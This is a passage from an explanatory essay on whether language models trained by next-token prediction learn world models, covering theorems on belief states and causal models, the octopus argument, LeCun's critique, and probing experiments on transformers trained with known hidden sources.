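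The theorems also put no limit on computation. The text "48,611 × 53,993 =" determines what comes next, so an ideal predictor gives the correct digits a probability of 1, but a real predictor still has to compute them. The question and general knowledge of physics may likewise determine the professor's answer, even if finding it takes a long derivation that a given network can't carry out.

### Information available in the context

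Even if a network predicted perfectly, its activations would not necessarily encode the belief state. The theorem about causal states shows that they are as good for prediction as the whole history. But a transformer has the whole history, up to the length of its context window, and its attention can reread earlier positions at every step.

A table with six rows is enough to predict Zero-One-Random as well as possible from the fourth token on. Only six strings of three tokens can occur: 001, 010, 011, 100, 101 and 110. Each determines the position in the cycle. The table has no state that it carries forward and updates, though one could say that it tracks the position, since it sorts the strings correctly.

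A recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, reads one token at a time and carries all its information about the past in a single set of activations. Unlike a transformer, it cannot look back at earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues derive from Shalizi and Crutchfield's work that a recurrent network that predicts the next token perfectly must hold all the information relevant to the entire future in those activations. They call the implication for transformers "much less obvious". They hypothesized that the information must be present somewhere across a transformer's layers, tested this by training small transformers, and found belief states in them.

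*The Belief State Transformer* (2024), however, proves that for some source there is a next-token predictor whose final activation vector is not a belief state. A second theorem extends this to models trained to predict a fixed number of tokens at once. In Zero-One-Random, for example, the final vector after "01" and after "10" could contain only the probability 1/2. When the next token arrives, the network could use attention to look back at the earlier tokens and work out the new prediction from scratch. The theorems show that a belief state is not guaranteed, but they don't show that trained transformers usually behave this way. They also concern only the final vector, while Shai and colleagues' hypothesis covers all the layers.

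*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) proves that the final vector is guaranteed to be a belief state if a second condition is added to correct next-token prediction. The vector must give the correct next-token probabilities, and the vector and the next token together must be enough to determine the next final vector. The proof applies these conditions repeatedly. The vector gives the probabilities for the next token, that token and the vector determine a new vector, the new vector gives the probabilities for the following token, and so on to the end of the text.

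Suppose again that a network has the same final vector after "01" and after "10", and that the next token is 0. The token after "010" must be 0 and the token after "100" must be 1, so the new vectors have to differ. But a rule that computes the new vector from only the previous vector and the latest token would give the same result in both cases. For such a rule to work, the network must have different vectors after "01" and "10", even though the next-token probability is 1/2 after both. Teoh and colleagues build this extra condition into training because, they argue, ordinary next-token training does not reward a transformer for compressing the past into such a state.

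Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that if the correct next-token probabilities are a function of a network's internal vector, then some way of reading the vector reaches the lowest possible loss. Hong also proves that if two histories have different next-token probabilities but produce the same vector, no later processing of that vector can tell them apart.

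A network whose vector never changes predicts its own next vector perfectly, but the vector contains no information about the text. On Zero-One-Random, such a network could do no better than give 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each time, for a loss of 1 bit per token. The lowest possible average loss is 1/3 of a bit, because only every third token is random. Hong also describes the opposite case, in which the token predictions are perfect but part of the vector wanders at random without affecting any token probability. A system that repeatedly predicts its own vector without reading new text then accumulates error in proportion to the number of steps.

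### What a distinction is worth to the loss

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that this loss, multiplied by the length of the text, equals the entropy of the source plus a measure of how far the model's probabilities for whole texts are from the true ones. No predictor can reduce the entropy of the source, so the loss reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. In practice no network reaches this minimum on human text, so it is useful to ask what the remaining gap consists of.

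Chedid divides the gap in two, using a result by Silva and colleagues:

excess loss = information about the next token that the activations have lost + error in using the information they still have

In Chedid's example, one context gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an equally common context gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If the network's activations are the same for both contexts, the best available prediction is 0.5 for each token, which makes the loss 0.53 bits per token higher than predicting the true probabilities would. If the final step of the network turns those activations into 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the loss rises by about another 0.03 bits. Further training of the final step can remove only that 0.03. The loss is a single number, so it doesn't show how much of the excess comes from the shared activations and how much from the final step.

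The loss also averages over all tokens. Suppose a distinction saves one bit whenever it matters, but it matters at only one token in 10,000. Learning it lowers the average loss by 0.0001 bits. If a model's loss is 3 bits per token, that is one part in 30,000, and a model that hasn't learned the distinction could make up the difference by predicting commas slightly better. But the rare tokens may be the ones people care about, such as the word that reveals where the letter was or whether the pressure rises.

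A distinction that has little effect on the average loss can still matter often enough for a network to learn it. In a trillion tokens of training text, a distinction that matters once in 10,000 tokens matters 100 million times. Whether a network learns it depends on how hard it is to compute, how much capacity the network has, and whether something simpler gives most of the benefit.

The amount of data also limits what a network learns. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) considers an artificial source in which a tree of rules expands a hidden symbol into further hidden symbols, level by level, and finally into tokens, much as a grammar expands a sentence into phrases and words. The ideal predictions for this source can be computed exactly, but transformers approach them only with enough training examples. With fewer, they recover the rules only to a limited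 depth, which increases with the number of examples, and their predictions are correspondingly worse. A network that falls short of the ideal can therefore still have learned the lower levels of the tree.

A network's size also limits what it can keep track of. Shai and colleagues expect that, to reach the minimum loss, a network needs at least as many dimensions in its residual stream as the simplest model of the source has hidden states. They note that natural language would require far more than any network has. For example, thirty people who may each be in one of two rooms can be arranged in about a billion ways. A complete belief state assigns a probability to each arrangement, but a residual stream holds only thousands of numbers. If the people move independently, thirty probabilities can represent the belief state without loss. If they follow one another around, a network that keeps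 only thirty numbers loses some accuracy, and the theory of perfect prediction doesn't determine which distinctions it will drop.

A finite network may also learn rules that work in most cases but not all. Teoh and colleagues cite several studies in which transformers learned complicated shortcuts that fit the training data but failed on new cases. A network predicting where a character will look for her keys could track every move of the keys, or it could repeat the last place the text mentioned near the word "keys". If both rules give the right answer in nearly all the training stories, the loss barely differs between them. The rules can give different answers when someone moves the keys and the text refers to them only by a pronoun.

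## Why predicting text and modelling its causes can come apart

In the weather diary, the words depended directly on the state of the town. In ordinary text, a writer comes between the world and the words. Someone who writes that a museum opens on Mondays believes that it does, wants to help a reader, and follows conventions for giving opening hours. The museum may have changed its hours in January, which would make the belief false. To predict the sentence, a network needs information about what the writer believes, whether or not it is true.

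### Writers as causes of text

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes how a writer's beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be lead to an intention to communicate something, which then leads to words. The training data contain only the words. Andreas imagines a text that sets out the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it, a predictor has to work out what else a person with this belief would be likely to say, and botany is of little use for that.

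Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 documents, each a list of ten statements by a single author. A-authors drew on one set of statements, B-authors on another, and O-authors on both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. No document named its author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on these documents and then used it to generate new ones. Of the generated documents, 31% were consistent with an A-author, 33% with a B-author, and 36% only with an O-author. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy in new documents. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A-documents, it produced A-statements 89% of the time. So the activations carried information about the author, and changing them changed the output accordingly, which roughly satisfies Harding's first two tests.

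He also adds to the evidence on the 2017 review network. When the experimenters fixed its sentiment neuron at the highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. This suggests that the neuron can influence the output, but it doesn't show how much the network normally relies on it.

The encyclopedia network learned only about authors, because its data contained no evidence of whether the A-statements or the B-statements were true. Human text differs because facts are a common cause of many people's beliefs. A thousand people who describe central Paris agree about most of it because they have all walked the same streets, but many of their mistakes differ. One description of the city plus a list of typical mistakes takes up much less room than a thousand separate sets of beliefs. A network with limited capacity can therefore predict text better by modelling the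 facts as well as the writers.

When people share a mistake, though, the loss rewards predicting the mistake. If most writers in some context repeat the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains, a good predictor gives the myth a high probability there. A false statement can therefore be an accurate prediction, and it doesn't show that the network has no representation of the fact. In one of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 continued a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story made Pat a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and then explained why this was wrong. A single chosen example is weak evidence about the model, but it illustrates how predicting a text can require both a fact and a character's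 false belief about it.

### Identical data from different causes

Even when writers report only what they have correctly observed, their reports may not determine what causes what. Suppose a factory log records every minute whether a pump is running and whether a lamp is lit. Both are on in 45% of entries, both are off in 45%, only the pump is on in 5%, and only the lamp is on in 5%.

At least three machines would produce this log. In the first, the pump starts and stops at random, and the lamp follows it with probability 0.9. In the second, the lamp goes on and off at random, and the pump follows the lamp with probability 0.9. In the third, a hidden timer controls both, and each follows the timer with probability of about 0.947. The machines differ only when someone intervenes, which means setting a variable by hand:

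| Machine | Lamp lit, if the log shows the pump on | Lamp lit, if someone turns the pump on | Pump on, if someone turns the lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump controls lamp | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Lamp controls pump | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Timer controls both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three machines are observationally equivalent, so a perfect predictor of the log gives the same probabilities for all of them and reaches the same loss, about 1.47 bits per entry. Neither more data nor a larger network can reveal which machine produced the log. The order of the entries doesn't reveal it either. A network that reads "pump on" first learns that the lamp is probably lit, but by the product rule it could just as well have predicted the pump from the lamp.

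Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this point, the causal hierarchy theorem. Richens and Everitt (2024) summarize it in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. The probabilities of everything one can observe are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. Further assumptions can sometimes fill the gap. For example, some statistical methods recover the direction of cause and effect if effects are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. With the pump and the lamp, the numbers in the log are the same in both directions, so these methods cannot determine which one causes the other.

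### Text that reports experiments

Human text records interventions as well as observations, in sentences such as "I turned the pump on by hand, but the lamp stayed dark". To predict how such a sentence ends, a network needs the probabilities for interventions. Suppose the lamp controls the pump, and the lamp is lit with probability 0.5 when someone turns the pump on by hand. If the network still assigns that outcome a probability of 0.9, its loss is about 0.74 bits higher on average, so training can teach it to distinguish interventions from observations.

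Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a loophole in the theorem and deny that it makes a language model causal. In their example, a scientist can collect altitude and temperature readings from towns and mountains and infer that higher altitude causes colder air. A language model can pick up the same answer from an encyclopedia article.

Zečević and colleagues express the difference with structural causal models, which are sets of equations that compute each variable from its causes and some noise. One model produces the temperature readings. A second, "meta" model produces statements about the first, so someone who only observes those statements can answer questions about interventions in the first model. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the answer and giving that answer minimized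 the loss. On this view, the language model repeats causal knowledge that people gained by other means.

They admit that the conjecture would be extremely hard to prove, because someone would have to identify the process behind the causal statements in the training text. One of their own tests is some evidence against it. They asked about chains of causes with invented names such as "Quab" and "Blaong", so the training text could not have contained the facts. GPT-3 answered none of the six questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered all six. GPT-4 may well have learned from text that a cause of a cause is itself a cause, but applying that rule to new words takes more than reciting facts. Their general definition is also less strict than their conclusion. It counts a model as causal with respect to a question if the model can give the right answer about the intervention, even if it learned the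 answer from others, as most people learned how altitude affects temperature.

A network can also learn how to discover causes. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) generated random systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables influenced others. An expert program set each variable, recorded what changed, and used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A transformer-based network learned to predict the expert's actions, without acting itself during training. In every system used in training, D had no influence on E, either directly or through other variables.

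The team then let the network act in new systems where E depended most strongly on D. The network made its own interventions, used the link between D and E that they revealed, and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched several simple rules, including two based on correlations. It had learned a procedure that worked for a link it had not encountered in training, but the procedure no longer worked when the network could only observe the new systems and not intervene.

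Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained purely on next-token prediction. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two features. Chinchilla could then solve a new case in which the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had also selected examples that worked well on the first two features. The problems were small and constrained, and the researchers expect active learning to give more robust results.

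The paper's argument about text is broader than its experiments. A written report of an experiment still gives its reader evidence about the effects of an intervention. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore limits a text predictor most where people have only recorded what happened. Where people have intervened and written down the outcome, the text contains evidence that a log of observations lacks. The amount of this evidence depends on the subject, with a great deal on debugging software and very little on one particular factory's pump.

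### Theorems about competent agents

Richens and Everitt infer what an agent must have learned from how well it performs. They consider an agent that makes a decision, such as a prediction, and receives a score. Its regret is the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible. They prove that if an agent has low regret after every intervention from a large class, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. With zero regret, the model is exact.

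The pump and the lamp show how the proof works. Suppose an agent must bet on whether the lamp is lit without seeing the machine. It knows the probability *p* that someone has turned the pump on; otherwise, someone has forced the lamp off. If the pump controls the lamp, the lamp is lit with probability 0.9*p*, so the agent should bet on "lit" when *p* exceeds 5/9. If the lamp controls the pump, the lamp is lit with probability 0.5*p*, so "lit" is never the better bet. An observer who sees only where the bets change can therefore distinguish the two machines and recover the 0.9. The full proof uses many such mixtures of interventions to reconstruct the whole network of causes, apart from a few finely tuned cases in which a cause never affects the expected score.

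A text predictor meets some of the theorem's assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect what determines its score, and predicting a training text does not change the text. The best decision must also depend on the state of the world, as it does in prediction. The theorem's other condition is harder to meet. It requires low regret after every intervention in the class, applied to every variable that influences the score. For text, these variables include everything that shapes what people write, from the pump to the writer's mood. Pretraining measures performance only on existing text, so a model with an excellent average loss may still do badly when asked what would happen if someone turned the pump on.

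However, an experimenter can describe an intervention in a prompt. A model that continued all such prompts correctly would meet the theorem's conditions, and would have to contain the causal information. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer interventions still requires part of that information. They also note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, so no amount of training on the factory log will produce an agent that passes the test.

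A second theorem is about agents that pursue goals over many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. The agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* sub-goals, and its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who can query the agent with different goals can then compute an estimate P̂ such that

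|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and 0.03 when *n* is 501.

A robot that pushes a sticky door 100 times can show where the estimate comes from. Before it starts, the robot must press one of two buttons to choose its goal, either that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. If the door opens on 70% of pushes, a competent robot changes its choice at about *k* = 70. Someone who varies *k* and watches which button the robot presses can therefore estimate the 70% without looking inside the robot.

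Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent always acts the same way in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption. An agent that samples its actions from a probability distribution still reveals the rules of its environment if δ is below 1/2, and the error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer. An agent that acts randomly must therefore still learn how the world works to be competent. Cifuentes also extends the result to environments that the agent only partly observes.

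This theorem is harder to apply to a text predictor. A network fresh from pretraining has no goals, and its only "action" is to append a token, so the rules of its environment contain no information about doors. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which is optimal only for goals on the next step need not have a world model. This second result fits next-token prediction less well than it seems to, because it is about what an observer can infer from an agent's choice of action. A language model outputs a probability for every token, which reveals much more than a choice.

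A chat system that uses tools to carry out long tasks comes closer to the agent the theorem describes, since the prompt supplies a goal and the tools let it act. The longer and more varied the tasks it reliably completes, the stronger the case that it has learned how its environment works. Real environments break the theorem's other assumptions, because their rules change and some actions are irreversible. The theorem also proves only that the agent's behaviour encodes information about the environment. It doesn't prove that the agent uses an internal model to plan, which Harding's test of use would check.

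### The octopus on the cable

Even an accurate causal model might not be *about* anything. In 2020, Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller argued that training on linguistic form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" (quoted in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, 2021). They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is normally something outside language. On their view, understanding a sentence means working out that intention from the words.

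*You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023) retells their thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. It then starts answering A in B's place. A notices nothing until a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

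The definition and the story are separate arguments. If understanding requires a link to something outside language, a system that has only language lacks understanding by definition. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* accepts this for some common definitions of meaning but not all, and criticizes researchers for citing this argument as if it were a finding about how well particular systems perform. The story instead predicts a failure that A can observe. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that this kind of test has the same serious drawbacks as the Turing test, in which a judge must tell a machine from a person by its messages.

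Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, notes that the argument relies on an implicit comparison between the octopus and a language model. This comparison is weakest where the octopus fails. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) replies that the octopus lacks crucial information, so its failure doesn't show that models trained on broad data can't understand. The two castaways may never have mentioned bears before the attack, whereas a language model's training text includes survival manuals, hunters' memoirs and news reports of bear attacks. A person who had read all of these but never seen a bear could give A sensible advice. The story therefore shows that a predictor fails when its text contains too little about the subject, but leaves open what it can do when the text contains a lot.

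### What form alone can yield

Bender and Koller also discussed a programming language, where meaning is easier to define. They argued that a system which sees only source code cannot learn what the programs compute. Critics answered that programmers also write tests. A line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" states that two expressions have the same value, and programmers usually write tests that they expect to pass. Sentences can similarly state that two phrases refer to the same thing, as in "This cat is the cat that Mary owns."

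In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could get from such statements. They imagined an oracle that correctly answers whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is more help than real text provides. The learner must turn each expression into a representation that lets a second program answer the same questions without access to the oracle.

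If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic, the learner can succeed. To represent an expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first that does. It uses that string's position in the order as the representation, so "2+2" and "4" get the same number and "5" gets a different one.

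If values depend on context, the learner can fail. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages whose programs test whether a number is smaller than a constant M. The languages differ only in M, which may be any whole number or infinity. If M is infinite, every test is true. But the tests for all numbers up to a million are also true if M is a million and one, so no finite number of questions can establish that M is infinite. They prove that no program can learn every language in this family from such questions.

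This result supports Bender and Koller's argument less than it might seem. Someone who could run the programs would have the same difficulty, because each run also tests only one number. The difficulty appears to come more from finite evidence, which every learner faces, than from a lack of contact with things outside the text. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claim about natural language, although they expect it to be, if anything, harder than code.

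Their positive result is also limited, because the learner discovers which expressions are equal but not what any of them stands for. Similarly, if the resident writes "blip" and "blop" in the weather diary instead of "umbrella" and "sunglasses", a careful reader can still discover that there are two hidden states, that each usually lasts for several days, and that one makes "blip" more likely. But the reader can't tell from the diary whether those states are wet and dry weather or a neighbour's good and bad moods.

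Some researchers think that relations of this sort are a large part of meaning. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. "Aunt", for example, is tied to "sister", "parent" and "child", and a chess bishop is defined by how it moves in relation to the board and the other pieces. The computational linguist Christopher Manning goes further in Weil's article, describing a word's meaning as "simply a description of the contexts in which it appears". Bender would reply that such relations only connect words to other words. Piantadosi and Hill's view is more plausible for "aunt" than for "red", since someone could know that orange lies between red and yellow and still be unable to pick out a red apple.

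A network needs less than this to have a world model. The reader of the "blip" diary tracks a real state of the town and how it changes, without knowing what that state is. Human text also contains many more relations than the diary, so an interpretation that confused weather with moods would soon contradict sentences about roofs, rivers and harvests. Bender and Koller's definition may rule out understanding, but it still allows a network to have a structure that matches the world and helps to predict text about it.

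### What text leaves out

The AI researcher Yann LeCun doubts that text carries enough of this structure. In a debate with the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, which The Decoder reported, he said that a language model trains on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in a similar amount of data, about 10¹⁴ bytes, through the eyes. Children learn within months of birth that objects fall and continue to exist when out of sight, but LeCun said language models struggle with basic physical tasks.

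The report's numbers don't quite agree. It puts the optic nerve's capacity at 20 megabytes a second, which would be about 10¹⁵ bytes over four years for a child who is awake 11 hours a day. A total of 10¹⁴ bytes fits a rate of 2 megabytes a second. More importantly, bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Most of what the eye sends in one moment repeats the moment before. "The glass fell off the table and broke" takes about 40 bytes and a video of the same event takes millions, but the sentence contains the part that matters most for predicting what happens next.

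LeCun's argument is stronger when it is about kinds of information. People tend to write down what their readers don't already know, so few texts mention that a falling glass doesn't hover. An unstated fact can still affect what people write. In stories about falling glasses, for example, someone usually sweeps up the pieces. But other facts, such as how hard to grip a wet glass so that it neither slips nor cracks, have almost no effect. According to the theory of causal states, even a perfect predictor doesn't need a detail that never affects the text, however much text there is.

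Brown answered that simple objectives can have complex results, as evolution shows, and that models now solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. He also cited studies that found pathways for mathematics that nobody had programmed into the networks. This is good evidence against the idea that models only repeat their training text. It is less relevant to LeCun's point, because text probably omits less about mathematics than about any other subject. A proof can be written out completely, unlike the skill of carrying a full tray.

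LeCun also objects to token prediction as a method. He argues that it works for language because a vocabulary is finite, but that nobody can list everything that might happen next in a video, and that attempts to predict video pixel by pixel have failed for 20 years. He proposes systems that predict an abstract summary of the next scene and ignore the unpredictable detail. His argument is a reason to learn from video differently, but it doesn't show that a text predictor has learned nothing about the events people describe. The writer of a text has already chosen which details to keep. A network trained on that text can model those details and their causes, but it would need another kind of data to model the grip on a wet glass.

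## Experiments on data with a known hidden source

We can't calculate what an ideal reader of human text should believe, because we can't list the text's causes. Some researchers therefore build the source themselves. They write a small random program with hidden states, train a transformer only on its output, and use the update rule for belief states to calculate the ideal belief after every possible input. Then they look for those beliefs in the network's activations.

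They usually look with linear regression. If *a* is the list of activations and *b* the belief state, a computer searches for the table W and the offsets *c* that make

b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible over all inputs. This is a linear probe, so it has little power to work out the belief by itself.

### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues introduced this design in their 2024 study of belief states. One of their sources, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own letter, A, B or C. At every step the source has a 90% chance of staying in the same state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then emits the letter of its current state with probability 85% and each of the other letters with probability 7.5%. A reader who starts with no information and sees an A should give the three states probabilities of 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If a B follows, these become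 36%, 59% and 5%.

Three probabilities that add to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Reading an A squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy in the A corner, and each of the other letters does the same in its own corner. The three possible next letters then make three smaller copies of each copy. After ten letters there are 59,049 possible sequences, and their belief states form a fractal.

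The network had four layers, 64 activations in the residual stream at each position, and a context window of ten tokens. Its training data contained only letters. After training, Shai and colleagues found a plane in the 64-dimensional space of final-layer activations on which the inputs formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

With 64 numbers to combine, a regression might produce the fractal from almost any data. To rule this out, the team shuffled the belief states, so that each input was paired with the belief state of another input. The target was the same fractal, but the regression now mapped every input to the centre of the triangle. They also fitted W on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, where the error was about the same. When they repeated the fit at several points during training, the fractal emerged gradually, and the fit improved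 as the cross-entropy loss fell.

The network outputs only probabilities, but its activations carry accurate information about hidden states that never appeared in the training data. This shows that a stochastic system can track the hidden source of its data.

It is less clear how much of this information the network had to learn. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained 15 small transformers on sources with four hidden states and six symbols. All of them came close to the best possible loss, and a linear probe recovered their belief states well. But a probe on an untrained transformer did about as well. On sources of medium difficulty, the average mismatch with the ideal belief was 0.0246 nats for trained networks and 0.0247 for untrained ones (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A probe that used only the last four symbols, with no network, did better, with a mismatch of 0.0114.

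A network with random parameters still mixes recent tokens into its activations, and in a source like this the recent tokens contain most of the evidence about the hidden state. The probe only has to find the right mixture. This makes it hard to meet Li and colleagues' requirement that no equally simple function of the input give the same result, and these belief probes don't meet it. Shai and colleagues' networks did improve during training, which counts in their favour, but a high probe score on a trained network is weak evidence by itself.

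### Distinctions that the next token doesn't need

Another weakness of Mess3 as a test is that its next-token probabilities determine the belief state, as they do for the weather diary. The probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 + 0.659*b*, where *b* is the current probability of the A state, and the same formula holds for the other letters and their states. The fractal may therefore show only that the network has computed the probabilities it must output.

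In the Random-Random-XOR process, two states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. The process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. Any two tokens on their own look like two coin tosses, and the pattern appears only in threes. Suppose one reader knows that a new triple is about to start, and another knows that the current triple began with a 0. Both should give the next bit a probability of 1/2, but the second reader also knows that the bit after that will be a copy of it.

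A reader of this process can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which have identical next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's representations of these states with the distances between the ideal belief states. R², the share of the variation in one set of distances that the other accounts for, was 0.95. It was only 0.31 when they used distances between the next-token probabilities instead of the belief states. The activations therefore distinguished histories that had the same next-token probabilities.

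The structure appeared only when the team joined the activations of all the layers into one long list, not in any single layer. The layout of a transformer helps explain this. At each position, the final layer's output is used only to predict the next token, while attention at later positions uses the activations of earlier layers. A distinction that matters only for later tokens is therefore useful in the earlier layers and can disappear before the output. This is consistent with the proof in *The Belief State Transformer* that the final vector need not be a belief state.

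Joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many numbers to combine, which makes a good fit easier. The shuffled and held-out controls that Shai and colleagues describe were for Mess3, so the Random-Random-XOR result is less protected against this problem, although next-token probabilities would still explain that result poorly. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen parameters that predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly, even though its belief states are not linearly readable. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require the linearly readable arrangement that training happened to produce.

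### Reading a belief and changing it

Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks used the belief states. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran that test on the original Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They moved its activations along the plane a probe had found, by the amount that should turn one belief into another, and checked whether the output changed to match the new belief.

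With ordinary least squares, the kind of regression used in 2024, the output hardly moved. The reason lies in how the method assigns weights. For each independent direction in the activations,

weight = covariance with the belief / variance of the activations

The regression divides by each direction's variance, so a direction that barely varies gets an enormous weight even if it correlates only slightly with the belief. The probe then reads the belief from small variations that have almost no influence on the output. Ridge regression limits the weight by adding a penalty to the variance in the denominator. Emneby and colleagues also tried searching directly for the activations whose replacement has the right effect, without considering how well the belief can be read from them.

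| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The most accurate probe was by far the worst at identifying what the network uses. Its plane was almost at right angles to the one the direct search found. But the same network contained a plane that passed the test, so its output does depend on information about the belief state.

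This partly satisfies Harding's test of use. However, Emneby and colleagues changed the activations immediately before the output, where a good predictor must have some form of the next-token probabilities. In Mess3, those probabilities are equivalent to the belief state. A stronger test would change the belief state in an early layer and check predictions several tokens later.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a related experiment on a transformer that predicts interacting agents. The researchers replaced the part of the activations that carried the belief about one agent with the belief implied by a different history. The network's predictions then fit that history almost as well as they normally fit the real one. They also blended the two beliefs in varying proportions and concluded that the network had learned how predictions depend on beliefs, instead of memorizing particular cases.

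There is also some evidence about how a transformer computes a belief. The ideal rule updates the belief one token at a time, but attention reads all the earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) adjusted the ideal equations to account for this parallel processing. The adjusted equations predicted in detail the attention weights of trained networks and the shapes their activations formed. The networks appear to carry out a partial, parallel version of the ideal update.

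### Several hidden processes at once

A joint belief state grows very fast with the number of parts in the source, but if the parts are independent, separate beliefs about each one hold the same information. For five independent parts with three states each, a joint belief state gives a probability to each of 3⁵ = 243 combinations. This takes 242 numbers, because the probabilities add up to one. Separate beliefs take two numbers per part, or ten in all.

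*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these a transformer uses. The experiment ran five processes in parallel. Three were versions of Mess3 and two came from quantum physics, and the state of each process takes two numbers to describe. Each combination of the five outputs became a single token with an arbitrary number, which gave a vocabulary of 433 including a start marker. Nothing in the data indicated that token 347, for example, stood for five separate symbols.

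Accounting for 95% of the variation in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The separate encoding would need 10 and the joint encoding 135 (its other dimensions vary too little to count towards the 95%). The result was similar in a network with 480 dimensions, which had plenty of room for the joint encoding. The five parts occupied nearly perpendicular planes. Even the starting vectors for the tokens, before any attention, were organized by the five hidden symbols.

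Tracking the parts separately did lose accuracy in another experiment, where the researchers replaced some tokens at random so that a reader could never be sure whether a token was real. If a token is very surprising given what the reader believes about one part, it is probably noise, so the reader should also give less weight to what it suggests about the other four. The ideal beliefs about the parts then depend on one another, and ten numbers can't represent them exactly.

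At every noise level, the networks settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later spread into more dimensions and predicted better. The researchers conclude that transformers are inherently biased toward representing separate parts, even when this makes their predictions less accurate. The early result could also arise because gradual training generally tends to learn whatever reduces the loss fastest and leave refinements for later. Either way, the result suggests how a network could represent something about a complicated world in a few thousand dimensions, by tracking the parts and ignoring some of the connections between them.

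In this experiment, the belief about each part corresponds exactly to the probabilities of that part's next symbol. The study is therefore about how networks arrange predictive information. It doesn't test whether they keep more than the next prediction requires, as the harder Random-Random-XOR experiment did.

### A walker on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses a source with a more familiar kind of state. A walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 random steps left, right, up or down, but must finish at a fixed point. The network is given up to eight of the moves and predicts the next. An ideal prediction depends only on the walker's position relative to the finishing point and the number of steps left, not on the order of the earlier moves. The number of steps left matters because a walker who is far from the finishing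 point with few steps left has to head straight for it.

The researchers trained small transformers on three versions of the walk: one that returned to the start, one with two possible finishing points, and one with obstacles. After the first attention step, the activations closely tracked three quantities: the horizontal and vertical displacement, each divided by the number of steps so far, and the logarithm of that number. The researchers also ran the regression in reverse, predicting the whole activation vector from these quantities, and got an R² between 0.86 and 0.99. The three quantities therefore explained most of the variation in the activations at that stage.

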